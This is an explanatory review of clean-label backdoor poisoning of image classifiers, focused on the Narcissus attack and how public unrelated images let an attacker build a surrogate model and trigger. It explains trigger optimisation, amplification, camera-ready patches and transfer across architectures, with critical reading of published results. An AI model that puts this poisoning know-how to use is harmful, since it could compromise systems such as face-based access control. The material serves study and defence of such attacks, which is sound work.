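# Unrelated public images as a resource for data poisoning attacks

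## Poisoned training images and what the attacker is assumed to know

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or adds some of the training examples but does not tamper with the trained model. In image classification, the best-known form is the backdoor attack, which makes a model work normally on ordinary images but give an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain pattern appears. For years, the least conspicuous backdoor attacks relied on the strong assumption that the attacker could see most or all of the victim's training set. Research since 2022 has weakened that assumption by showing that public images from other datasets can stand in for the part of the training set the attacker cannot see, even if they show different people, different objects or a different kind of thing altogether.

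### How a classifier learns, and how a backdoor gets in

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training requires a collection of labelled images and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. This loss is about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes that change and moves on to the next batch, usually passing over the whole collection many times. Any feature that helps to predict the label can lower the loss, so training does not separate features that people find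 meaningful, such as a beak or a wing, from accidental ones, such as a coloured square in a corner.

A backdoor makes a model misclassify images that carry a particular mark. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stop sign with a small yellow square on it. The compromised model classifies the plain sign correctly but classifies the marked one as a speed limit sign. The square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to assign to images with the trigger. The victim model is the one that learns from the corrupted data, and the poisoned examples are the training examples that the attacker altered or inserted.

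The simplest way to plant a backdoor is BadNets, which dates from 2017. The attacker takes images from various classes, stamps a small patch on each, changes their labels to the target class and returns them to the training set. If the target class is "bird", for example, trucks and frogs with the patch are all labeled "bird". Since the patch is the only thing these images share, it is the easiest feature for a model to use to predict their label. This is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images have wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and found that about 75 poisoned images were enough. The attack's weakness is that anyone who looks through the data can see the wrong labels.

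### Why correct labels make the attack harder

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images still match their labels to a human eye because the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class. If that class is "bird", adding only the BadNets patch to a few bird images fails almost completely. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, tested the patch on 25 CIFAR-10 images with true labels and with false ones. The trained model assigned only 2.60% of patched test images to the target class when the labels were true, compared with 88.12% when they were false.

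The loss explains most of the gap. For a single example, training pushes up the model's score for the labelled class with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. Suppose a half-trained model sees a patched truck labelled "bird" and gives "bird" a probability of 0.01. The push is 0.99, and the patch is the only feature the model can use to fit the label. If the same model sees a patched bird, it might give "bird" a probability of 0.99 because of the beak and wings. The push is then only 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from the patch. Early in training, before the model can recognise birds, the two pushes are similar, and the model may learn a weak link between the patch and the label from patched birds. But it is also learning to recognise beaks and wings from thousands of unpatched birds, and those features are soon enough to classify the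 patched birds too. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a competition between the trigger and the ordinary content of the target class.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, separated two causes of weaker attacks by holding the number of poisoned images fixed and varying where they came from. The attack worked best with images from all classes, less well with relabelled images from a single other class, and worst with correctly labelled images from the target class (the clean-label case). With a single other class, the trigger appears in training only alongside that class's features, such as those of cars, but must later work on frogs and ships, which lack them. The clean-label case has the same problem, and the model can also learn the target label from the images' own features instead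 of the trigger.

An attacker can overcome the competition by poisoning enough of the target class, but the model then becomes less accurate on clean images of that class. In the experiments of Zeng and colleagues, simple triggers on correctly labelled images succeeded more than 90% of the time once the attacker had poisoned 70% of the target class. By then the model had come to depend on the trigger, and its accuracy on clean images of that class had fallen from 94% to around 85%, while accuracy on every other class stayed above 89%. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole class, the model misclassified every clean image of it.

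### The numbers that describe an attack

That last result shows why one measure of accuracy is not enough. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the victim model classifies correctly. Target-class accuracy is the same measure for the target class alone. A ten-class model can lose nine percentage points on one class but less than one point overall, so a victim who checks only overall accuracy could easily miss the drop.

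The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the victim model assigns to the target class. Some attacks try to make the model misclassify images from every other class, while others use only one chosen source class. For these single-source attacks, ASR is measured only on images from that class, which is an easier test. Published tables sometimes list both kinds of ASR side by side.

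The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, but authors calculate it using different denominators. Twenty-five poisoned images in CIFAR-10 are 0.05% of the 50,000 training images and 0.5% of the 5,000 images in the target class. Dunnett and colleagues divide by the number of clean images instead of the total, which makes little difference at low rates but a noticeable one at high rates. For example, if 100 poisoned images are added to 800 clean ones, dividing by the clean images gives 12.5%, while dividing by the total gives 11.1%.

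The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel value when poisoning an image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each value move by at most 16 steps, about 6% of the range. Many papers treat a budget of 16/255 as the limit of what an inspector would overlook, but *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people can often spot such images. Halving the budget to 8/255 cut the attack success rate of that paper's own method from about 85% to about 37%.

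The budget limits only the training images. At test time there may be no one inspecting the input, and the attacker can apply the trigger more strongly than in the poisoned data, which is called test-time amplification. Turner and colleagues trained models on a faint trigger and tested them on the fully visible one. Wherever the faint trigger had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one succeeded nearly always. An ASR therefore means little unless the trigger's strength at test time is also known.

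### Three earlier attacks and their appetite for data

Researchers found cleverer ways than brute force to make a model rely on the trigger more than on the image's content. The three best-known early methods all need something from outside the target class.

The Label-Consistent attack of Turner and colleagues makes the content of the poisoned images harder to recognise. If the birds that carry the trigger are hard to recognise as birds, the loss on them stays high unless the model learns to use the trigger. One version blends each image slightly towards another class with a generative adversarial network, a model that produces synthetic pictures, which the attacker has to train on images of both classes. The other version adds an adversarial perturbation, a small pixel change computed to make a classifier fail, and computing it requires a classifier that can already tell the classes apart.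 With the second version, 75 poisoned images gave an ASR above 50% for half of the ten classes, whereas the plain patch had no effect with fewer than 300. During training, the loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, so the model was relying on the trigger.

In a side experiment that anticipates the later work, they gave the attacker a different network architecture and replaced CIFAR-10 with 50,000 pictures from CINIC-10, which covers the same ten classes with images from another source. The attack was weaker but still did much better than the plain patch. An attacker evidently doesn't need the victim's own pictures, though this one still knew all the classes and had images of each.

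*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data. The attacker takes a target-class image t and a source-class image with the trigger pasted on, s̃, then searches for an image z that makes the distance ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² as small as possible while differing from t by no more than the perturbation budget. Here f is a feature extractor, the part of a trained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. A person sees z as a harmless target-class picture, but its features are close to those of a triggered source image. When training draws the class boundary so that z falls on the target side, triggered source images therefore tend to fall there too. In two-class tests on pairs of ImageNet categories, accuracy on triggered source images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while clean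 accuracy stayed at 98%.

The method needs source-class images by design, and it also needs the right feature extractor f. The experiments assume that the victim downloads a known pretrained network and adjusts only its last layer or layers, so the attacker can compute distances in the same feature space the victim will use. Zeng and colleagues point out that an attacker without such a network would need clean images from all classes to train a comparable extractor.

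Sleeper Agent, the attack of Souri and colleagues, assumes that the attacker does not know the victim's network and that the victim trains it from scratch, from random parameters. Choosing the pixel changes with the greatest effect on the finished model would require training a new model for each candidate, so the attack compares two gradients instead. The first is the parameter change that training on the poisoned images would cause, and the second is the change that would make the model classify source images containing the trigger as the target class. The attack adjusts the pixels to bring the two gradients into nearly the same direction, by minimising one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so that ordinary training on the poisoned images also moves the model towards the backdoor. The ASR was 85% with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 25% with 50.

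To compute either gradient, the attacker needs a surrogate model, trained as a stand-in for the victim model. Sleeper Agent trains its surrogate on the victim's training set and retrains it several times while crafting the poisons. It also needs source-class images for the second gradient. The attack depends on a good surrogate. Poisons crafted on one network architecture and tested on others succeeded only about 30% of the time, although mixing several architectures in the surrogate recovered much of the lost success rate.

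Souri and colleagues compared the three older methods directly on networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the data poisoned. Average success rates were 80% for Sleeper Agent and about 4% for each of the other two. The Label-Consistent figure understates that method's strength, because they had to fade its patch to fit a 16/255 budget that the original attack did not impose. Zeng and colleagues poisoned far fewer images, only 25, and none of the three methods succeeded more than 6% of the time, even when the attacker had the full training set.

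### One contributor among many

Training data often comes from many sources, so an attacker who supplies some of it may not have access to the rest. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system whose developer gathers photographs from many users, with each person as a class. A malicious user can alter their own photographs before handing them over, but cannot alter anyone else's and may not know who else is taking part. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that grants permissions by face and has a backdoor triggered by sunglasses, so that anyone wearing them gets the target identity's access. It also describes other settings with the same structure, such as a plant classifier for which each species grows in one region and one local supplier photographs it.

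This attacker has images of one class, the target class, and does not change their labels. The attacker does not know the victim's network architecture, training procedure or other classes, but usually knows the purpose of the dataset, since a developer who wants contributions has to say what they are for. Someone who knows that the system will recognise faces can download other faces. Zeng and colleagues call such pictures public out-of-distribution (POOD) data. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different source or show different classes than the victim's training set, and public because anyone can download them. POOD data is also somewhat related to the victim's task. Zeng and colleagues' attack, Narcissus, uses these pictures to train a surrogate model, which it then uses to design a trigger.

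Without this kind of help, the single contributor has difficulty mounting an attack. Li and colleagues tested standard attacks when the attacker can reach only a few of the victim's images, only some of its classes, or only images from another source, and success rates fell under each restriction. Missing data also makes the poison harder to design, since eight of the ten earlier clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues compare need training data or a model trained on it to construct the poison.

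Even the weaker attacker is assumed to be fairly capable. The contributor's pictures have to reach the training set with their labels intact, and someone has to present the trigger to the deployed model later. Experiments also tend to let the attacker choose freely among all the images of the target class, which is realistic when the class is the attacker's own face, but hardly anyone holds every image of a class like "bird" in a general-purpose dataset.

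### How unrelated is unrelated?

"Out-of-distribution" can mean anything from images of the same kinds of objects by a different photographer to images of entirely different objects, and an attack that works with the first may fail with the second. The experiments can be roughly ordered by how different the images are.

| Relation to the victim's data | Victim's training set | Images the attacker uses instead |
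|---|---|---|
| Same classes, other source | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (Turner and colleagues) |
| Same task, other classes | PubFig, faces of 83 public figures | CelebA, other faces (Zeng and colleagues) |
| Same kind of picture, other subjects | CIFAR-10, ten kinds of animal and vehicle | Tiny ImageNet, 200 everyday categories (Zeng and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Another domain | GTSRB, 43 kinds of traffic sign | Tiny ImageNet (Nguyen and colleagues) |

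The word "unrelated" barely applies to the first row, because that attacker knows the victim's classes. Only the other three rows match the single contributor.

Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar inputs use a coarser scale. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data differs from the training set only in its classes, while far-OOD data also differs clearly in style. For CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet counts as near, while handwritten digits and close-ups of textures count as far. Whether a dataset is near or far depends on the dataset it is compared with. CIFAR-10 is near to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but *COOkeD* (2025) treats it as far from a collection of satellite photographs. For ImageNet, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a different criterion, how hard the images are to detect, because ImageNet's thousand classes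 are so diverse that similarity of meaning no longer gives a clear division.

Class separation, the requirement that the attacker's public images show none of the victim's classes, is also harder to guarantee than it sounds. Zeng and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both report no class overlap between Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but this is true only of the label names. Tiny ImageNet has a class "bullfrog", for example, and CIFAR-10 has a class "frog". *Embracing Unknown Step by Step* (2024) records that the maintainers of detection benchmarks remove 1,207 Tiny ImageNet pictures because they belong to CIFAR-10 classes. A surrogate model trained on the unfiltered set would therefore have been trained on pictures of some of the victim's other classes. The traffic-sign experiments are much less exposed to this problem, so they are the stricter test of what an attacker can do with unrelated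 pictures.

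## Designing a trigger on unrelated images: the Narcissus attack

Narcissus is a clean-label attack designed for a single contributor who has pictures of only one class. Zeng and colleagues posted it in 2022 and published a revised version in November 2023 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). The attacker first trains a surrogate model, mainly on public pictures from another dataset, and uses it to compute a faint pattern, the trigger. They add the trigger to a few of the target-class pictures they contribute. After the victim trains a model on the whole collection, the attacker adds a stronger copy of the trigger to any image they want that model to assign to the target class.

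### A trigger that agrees with its label

The earlier clean-label attacks start with an arbitrary trigger, such as a small chequered patch, and then try to make the model depend on it. Because the patch has nothing to do with the target class, such as birds, the model has to learn the connection from the poisoned images alone. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is why the earlier attacks need so many poisoned images and become weaker when the surrogate differs from the victim model. Narcissus instead computes a trigger that already counts as evidence for the target class.

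If the attacker had a copy of the finished victim model, they could look for a faint pattern that makes the model more confident that a picture of a bird shows a bird. A pattern that works on one picture might exploit that bird's pose or the branch under its feet, but one that works on thousands of bird pictures has to rely on something the model treats as typical of birds in general. Adding that pattern to a picture of a frog should then push the model's answer towards "bird".

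No such copy exists when the attacker designs the trigger, because the victim has not trained the model yet. Narcissus puts the surrogate in its place and solves the following problem:

δ* = arg min_{δ ∈ Δ} Σ_{(x, t) ∈ D_t} L(f_sur(x + δ), t)

Here D_t is the attacker's collection of target-class pictures, x is one of them, and t is the target label. The pattern δ lists an offset for each colour value of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so δ has 3,072 entries. The surrogate f_sur takes the altered picture x + δ and returns a probability for each class. L is the cross-entropy loss for the target label. Δ is the set of patterns the attacker allows. In the main experiments, it contains every pattern that changes no value by more than 16/255. The expression "arg min" means the δ in Δ that makes the sum smallest, and δ* is that pattern.

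Minimising the sum favours patterns that help with every picture over patterns that help a lot with only some. Suppose the surrogate gives three bird pictures "bird" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so that their losses add up to about 1.82. A pattern that raises the first two to 0.99 and leaves the third at 0.3 lowers the total to 1.22. A second pattern that raises the three to 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6 lowers it to 0.79, so the search would select it, although it leaves the surrogate less certain about the first two birds than the first pattern does. Yang and colleagues class δ as a universal trigger because the same δ is added to every picture. The Label-Consistent attack, by contrast, computes a separate disturbance for each picture and then adds an unoptimised patch.

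Narcissus also reverses the direction of that disturbance, making its poisoned images easier to recognise than the original pictures, whereas Label-Consistent makes them harder. This ought to weaken the attack, since a model learns little from a picture it already classifies with confidence. Zeng and colleagues attribute the trigger's success to its direction, which they call inward-pointing because it leads towards the middle of the target class. This direction depends mainly on how the pictures of that class cluster, and much less on where the boundaries with other classes run. If they are right, a victim model becomes partly sensitive to the trigger just by learning to recognise birds from ordinary pictures, and the poisoned images only have to strengthen that sensitivity.

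### Searching for the pattern and keeping it faint

The search starts from a blank pattern, δ = 0. In each round, the attacker's program adds the current pattern to a batch of target-class pictures and calculates how a slight change in each offset would affect the surrogate's loss. It averages the results over the batch and moves every offset a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, except that the network's parameters stay fixed and the pattern changes.

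This step does not keep the pattern faint, so it is followed in every round by a projection, which replaces the pattern with the nearest one in the allowed set Δ. When the only rule is a limit on each value, projection simply cuts off the excess. With a limit of 16 steps, an offset that has just moved from +14 to +19 goes back to +16, an offset of −20 becomes −16, and an offset of +3 stays where it is. The search then continues from the trimmed pattern, so the program optimises the trigger under the limit throughout instead of fading a strong pattern at the end.

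Zeng and colleagues also built a version that allows only smooth patterns, to evade detectors that look for fine-grained noise. Its projection step is a filter that removes fine detail from the pattern after each update.

### Why the surrogate learns in two stages

The attacker's own pictures alone cannot produce a useful surrogate, because they all have the same label. A network trained only on birds can bring its loss close to zero by predicting "bird" for every input, without learning what distinguishes a bird. The POOD pictures provide the contrast. The attacker first trains an ordinary classifier on them, using the public dataset's labels, then briefly continues training on the target-class pictures alone.

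Zeng and colleagues expect the first stage to teach the network low-level features that are useful for the whole task. For faces, these might be the contours of eyes and jaws, which a network can learn from any large set of faces. The second stage then quickly teaches it what distinguishes the target class. The attack still works without the second stage, but the search for the trigger takes many more rounds.

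A simpler plan would be to train the surrogate once on the public pictures and the target-class pictures together. Zeng and colleagues say this produces triggers of similar strength, though they give no figures. They prefer two stages because changing targets then takes less training. An attacker who has prepared a trigger for "bird" and now wants one for "frog" can keep the network from the first stage and repeat only the short second stage, whereas a merged surrogate would have to be trained again from the beginning. This helps an attacker with several possible targets. For someone who poisons photographs of their own face, and so has only one target, the two designs are about equally practical.

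### A stronger trigger at test time

The trigger changes pixel values in the poisoned images by up to 16/255 of their full range. Zeng and colleagues tripled it to 48/255, or about 19% of the range, in the test images that the victim model is meant to misclassify. They justify this by arguing that test images get less scrutiny, since they often arrive online and need an immediate answer, as in a self-driving car. They report that amplification raised the success rate but do not give the rate without it, so all their digital results are for the tripled trigger.

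The trigger also has to do more at test time than during training. On a training picture of a bird, it only has to add to the evidence for "bird", whereas on a test picture of a truck it has to outweigh everything that indicates a truck. A stronger pattern is more likely to do that.

Other attacks benefit from amplification too. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the trigger separately in training and testing for seven attacks, including BadNets and attacks that warp or recolour the image, but not Narcissus. They found that models trained on a weak trigger generally also respond to a stronger one, often as reliably as models trained on the strong trigger itself. This contradicted most researchers' assumption that an attack works best when the two strengths match. A trigger weaker than the one in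 the training data tended to fail. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes doubling the trigger at evaluation as common practice.

The rival attacks in the Narcissus experiments amplified their triggers even more. Hidden Trigger, Sleeper Agent and Label-Consistent also kept to 16/255 in the training images, but their test triggers used the full range of 255/255. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe their own trigger as smaller, which is true by the budget's measure, the largest change to any single value. But the rival triggers are patches that cover a small part of the image, while the Narcissus pattern covers all of it, so the comparison does not show which a person would notice first.

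A pattern of this kind also limits who can use the backdoor, because the attacker has to add precise offsets to the pixels of the file that the model receives. This is easy for someone who uploads a photograph to a website but much harder for someone standing in front of a camera.

### Results on three pairs of datasets

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on three victim datasets and paired each with a different public dataset for the surrogate. For Tiny ImageNet, they used Caltech-256, an older collection of photographs in 256 object categories. Both the surrogate and the victim model were ResNet-18, a common architecture with 18 layers. The attacker chose the images to poison at random from the target class, and each figure is an average over three such choices.

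| Victim's data and target class | Public data for the surrogate | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy, before and after poisoning | Target-class accuracy, before and after | Narcissus ASR | Label-Consistent ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "bird" | Tiny ImageNet | 25 of 50,000 | 95.59% → 95.20% | 93.60% → 94.10% | 97.36% | 3.21% |
| PubFig, Miley Cyrus | CelebA | 3 of 12,454 | 93.64% → 93.28% | 96.87% → 95.62% | 99.89% | 0.15% |
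| Tiny ImageNet, "bullfrog" | Caltech-256 | 50 of 100,000 | 64.82% → 64.65% | 70.00% → 70.00% | 85.81% | 1.72% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point in every case, and accuracy on the target class changed by little more than a point. A victim who checked either measure would have had no reason to suspect an attack. The rival attack had more information, because its surrogate was trained on the victim's own data from all classes.

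The victims also trained with random crops and, depending on the dataset, flips or rotations of their pictures. These standard ways to improve accuracy can make a trigger that sits in one place ineffective. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* found that such changes made a patch in a single corner almost useless, so the patch had to be repeated in all four corners. The Narcissus pattern covers the whole picture and remained effective.

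The result on faces is the most striking, since three photographs were enough. Even attacks with false labels mostly failed with so few. BadNets had an ASR of zero on PubFig, and Blend, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, reached 30.17%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that faces are an easy case because they vary less than general objects, which helps the attacker find a pattern that indicates one person and does not conflict with the features of the others. They also point to image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, a PubFig image gives the attacker about 150,000 values to adjust, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

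False labels did not help BadNets or Blend on Tiny ImageNet either, where both stayed below 0.5%. So labels alone cannot explain the gap between Narcissus and the other attacks. At these poison rates, an arbitrary trigger is often too rare for the model to learn, whatever the labels are.

The low figures for Label-Consistent need the same qualification. Turner and colleagues reported success from about 300 poisoned images upwards, with a faint trigger and augmented training data, and never claimed that their attack works with 25. The comparison shows that Narcissus needs far fewer images than the older attack, but it gives little evidence of how the two would perform at the older attack's usual scale. Zeng and colleagues also varied the share of the target class poisoned in CIFAR-10. Narcissus came close to complete success at 0.5%, while Label-Consistent and the simple triggers needed 70%.

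Zeng and colleagues state in the abstract of the CCS version that the poisoned images make up less than 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set. Only one of the three experiments, the one on CIFAR-10, is consistent with the 0.5% figure. Tiny ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so the 50 poisoned bullfrogs are 10% of their class. PubFig has about 150 pictures per person on average, so the three poisoned pictures are about 2%. This hardly matters for a contributor who supplies one whole class, but an outsider who can slip in only a few pictures among many would find the Tiny ImageNet attack considerably harder than one would expect from its overall poisoning rate of 0.05%.

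The figures in the table come from the 2022 version. The CCS abstract repeats that version's shares of poisoned data. Its one substantive change is to say that the attack uses public out-of-distribution data as well as samples from the target class. The 2022 abstract mentioned only the target class. Good First Issue's *reds-lab/Narcissus*, a directory entry for the CCS paper's official code, gives the same result for faces, 99.89% with three images.

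The attack also had some effect with much smaller perturbations. With a limit of 2/255 on changes to the training images, an eighth of the usual limit, 25 poisoned images produced an average ASR of 30.6% on CIFAR-10, with a spread of about eight percentage points either way across runs.

The main results are harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues do not appear to report how the tripled trigger affects a clean model, one that never trained on a poisoned image. Researchers have long known that a single pattern can fool a clean classifier on most images. The Narcissus trigger resembles such a pattern, since the search selects it for raising a network's confidence in one class, so at triple strength it might have some effect even without poisoning. Zeng and colleagues do list an ASR of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but that number probably describes pictures without the trigger.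 A model with 95.59% accuracy mistakes about that share of non-bird pictures for birds even without a trigger, and the same 0.44% appears in their results for a different trigger.

Later work makes it unlikely that this effect explains much of the success. When Nguyen and colleagues re-ran the attack with 25 images, the ASR was 56.16% when the birds were chosen at random and 13.06% when they were easy to recognise. A trigger that worked without any poisoning would have done equally well in both cases. Both rates were also well below the original 97.36%.

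### What the unrelated pictures contribute

One ablation experiment leaves out the second stage of surrogate training, so the surrogate learns from Tiny ImageNet alone and the attacker's bird pictures are used only in the search for the pattern. With the longest search, triggers from this surrogate had an ASR of 85.88% on CIFAR-10. Brief fine-tuning on birds raised it to 97.36%. A surrogate trained only on a public dataset was therefore enough for most of the attack's success.

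Fine-tuning mattered more when the search was short. With the shortest of four search lengths, the ASR was 70.63% without fine-tuning and 90.60% with the smallest amount. This fits the explanation that the search can still find a good trigger using a network not trained on the target class, but takes longer.

In all three pairs of datasets, the public images had something in common with the victim's. Tiny ImageNet has no class called "bird", but its 200 categories include the albatross, the goose and the king penguin, and a network that can distinguish an albatross from a goose has learned a good deal about feathers and beaks. Caltech-256 has a category for frogs, and the target class in Tiny ImageNet was the bullfrog. CelebA and PubFig both consist of photographs of famous people, so some of the same people may appear in both. The experiments demonstrate that an attacker can do without the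 victim's pictures, but not that the attacker can use pictures with no resemblance to the target.

The objective uses the surrogate's loss on the target label, but a classifier for the 200 Tiny ImageNet categories has no output for "bird". Fine-tuning can give the network a meaningful one. Zeng and colleagues do not explain which output they used for "bird" when they skipped the fine-tuning, which makes the 85.88% harder to interpret. If they used the output for an existing category, the pattern pointed towards that category, and the high success rate would be more surprising than they suggest.

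Too much fine-tuning made the trigger worse. After the longest fine-tuning and the longest search, the ASR was 83.80%, slightly lower than with no fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the surrogate fits the attacker's pictures so closely that its loss on them is almost zero. The trigger search is meant to lower the same loss on the same pictures. If the surrogate already gives every picture a probability of 0.999 for "bird", the loss can hardly fall further, and the gradient that should shape the trigger is close to zero.

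The figures are too irregular to support finer distinctions. Zeng and colleagues combined five amounts of fine-tuning with four lengths of search, and the ASR over the 20 combinations ranged from 70.63% to 97.36%. A longer search sometimes raised the ASR and sometimes lowered it. With the least fine-tuning, the ASR rose from 90.60% to 95.36% as the search grew longer and then fell back to 90.61%. The main result for CIFAR-10 is the highest of the 20 values, and the researchers identified the best combination by training victim models on CIFAR-10 itself. A real attacker could not do this without the victim's data and would have to take the settings from experiments on other datasets. On this evidence, an attacker who has not found the best settings can more realistically expect an ASR between 80% and 95%.

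The ablation also lacks a surrogate trained on all of CIFAR-10, which would show how much the attacker loses by using other images. A good trigger can also be made without a surrogate. The later Checkerboard attack by Yang and colleagues derives its pattern from a formula, without any data or model.

### Surrogates and victims with different architectures

Zeng and colleagues tested whether it matters that the attacker doesn't know the victim's network architecture. On CIFAR-10, they tried each pairing of ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and EfficientNet-B0 as the attacker's and victim's networks, with 25 poisoned images in each case. All three are convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters over it, but their layouts differ considerably.

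| Victim | ResNet-18 surrogate | GoogLeNet surrogate | EfficientNet-B0 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.36% | 99.50% | 82.05% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.55% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.97% | 100.00% | 87.82% |

Narcissus's lowest success rate was 82.05%. Sleeper Agent's fell to about 30% when its poisons moved to an unfamiliar architecture, even though it used 20 times as many. Matching the surrogate to the victim's architecture did not help Narcissus. The trigger from an EfficientNet surrogate was the weakest of the three against an EfficientNet victim, and the trigger from a GoogLeNet surrogate was the strongest against a ResNet victim.

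Zeng and colleagues noticed that GoogLeNet, the best surrogate, was also the most accurate classifier of the three. They infer that a surrogate's quality matters more than its similarity to the victim, because a network that separates classes well better captures what is typical of each. This fits their account of the inward-pointing trigger, but three architectures are a small sample, and many of the differences are within the range that the fine-tuning experiments produced on a single architecture. The clearer result is that the attack worked in all nine combinations of surrogate and victim, so a victim gains little protection by keeping its choice of network secret, at least among convolutional networks of this generation.

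### A trigger for the camera

Someone who cannot edit the picture cannot use the full-image pattern. Zeng and colleagues therefore designed a second trigger for pictures taken with a camera, a small square that covers one sixty-fourth of the image and that a person can hold up in front of the lens. A camera loses detail and shifts colours, and it may capture the square at any angle and in any part of the frame. To account for this, the researchers randomly placed the square, rotated it and changed its hue during the search, and minimised the average loss over all these variations. This method, known as expectation over transformation, produces a pattern that is rarely the best for any single view but works reasonably well for most of them.

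They then added the square to 50 bullfrog pictures in Tiny ImageNet, each time in a random place and at a random angle, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. For comparison, they trained one model on bullfrogs with a plain white square and another on bullfrogs with a square of random noise. To test each model, they displayed its trigger on a phone screen, brought the phone into a scene with other objects and checked the model's prediction. They did not amplify the triggers this time, since nobody can control exactly which pixel values a camera will record. Only the model trained with the Narcissus square changed its prediction to "bullfrog".

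The evidence that the trigger works through a camera is a video and a few screenshots. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many scenes they tried, how often the trigger worked, or at what distances and in what light. The demonstration also used a bright screen, which shows a pattern more faithfully than a printed sticker would, and a general object classifier instead of a face-recognition system. It shows that a trigger designed with the help of unrelated images can work through a camera at least some of the time. An attacker trying to fool a face scanner at a door would need to know how often it works, which would take a controlled test that counts successes and failures.

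## Why a trigger built on one dataset works on another

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons why a trigger designed on Tiny ImageNet should affect a model that someone else trains on CIFAR-10. One is that networks trained on different photographs share low-level features, and the other is that the trigger points towards the inside of the target class. They infer both mainly from how well the attack works. Better evidence comes from older research on fooling unpoisoned models and from a statistical analysis of backdoors.

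### What partial agreement is worth

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a class's score. To raise the score for "bird" as much as possible, an attacker changes each value by the full budget, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. An attacker who knows only a surrogate's weights has to use the surrogate's signs instead. Each change raises the victim's score where the two models' signs agree and lowers it where they disagree.

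Suppose that each of the victim's 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.02, and that the budget is 16/255 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If all the signs agree, the pattern raises the "bird" score by 3,072 × 0.02 × 16/255, or about 3.86. If the signs agree on only 60% of the values, the score rises by about 0.77, because the other 40% cancel two-thirds of the gain from that 60%.

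A random pattern of the same strength would typically move the score by only 0.07 in either direction, because its positive and negative effects nearly cancel. A surrogate that gets just 60% of the signs right therefore gives a pattern with about 11 times the effect of random noise. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of values in the image. For a 224 by 224 image, the size used in the face experiment, the same 60% agreement would give a pattern with about 78 times the effect of noise.

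A rise of 0.77 is still too small to change the model's answer. If the victim model assigns a picture of a truck a 1% chance of being a bird, and the other scores stay the same, the pattern raises that chance to about 2%. Tripling the pattern at test time adds 2.3 to the score and brings the chance to 9%.

The example leaves out that the victim also trains on the trigger. Each poisoned bird image moves the "bird" weights slightly towards the pattern, so agreement improves during training. If it rose from 60% to 80%, the tripled trigger would add 6.9 to the score, and the model would give the truck about a 91% chance of being a bird. On this account, the surrogate only has to provide some initial agreement.

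Deep networks are not linear, so these numbers are only an illustration. But *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites earlier research that also links transfer between deep networks to perturbations aligned with the models' weights.

### Patterns that mislead models nobody has poisoned

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes a trained model misclassify most of the images it is added to. In the original method, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it, an algorithm goes through a set of images, computes the extra change needed to push each one over a nearby decision boundary, and adds that change to the pattern. The researchers who discovered these patterns concluded that a model's boundaries must have a regular geometry that lets one pattern work on many images. Since the models are clean, experiments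 with such patterns measure the head start separately from anything a victim's model learns from poisoned data.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether the images used to create the perturbation have to resemble the victim's. They trained a generator, a network that changes each pixel value by at most 10/255, to make a fixed classifier mislabel pictures. The training images were about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays. They then used the generator to alter the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and counted how often the victim's prediction changed. This goal is easier than a backdoor's because any new label counts as a success.

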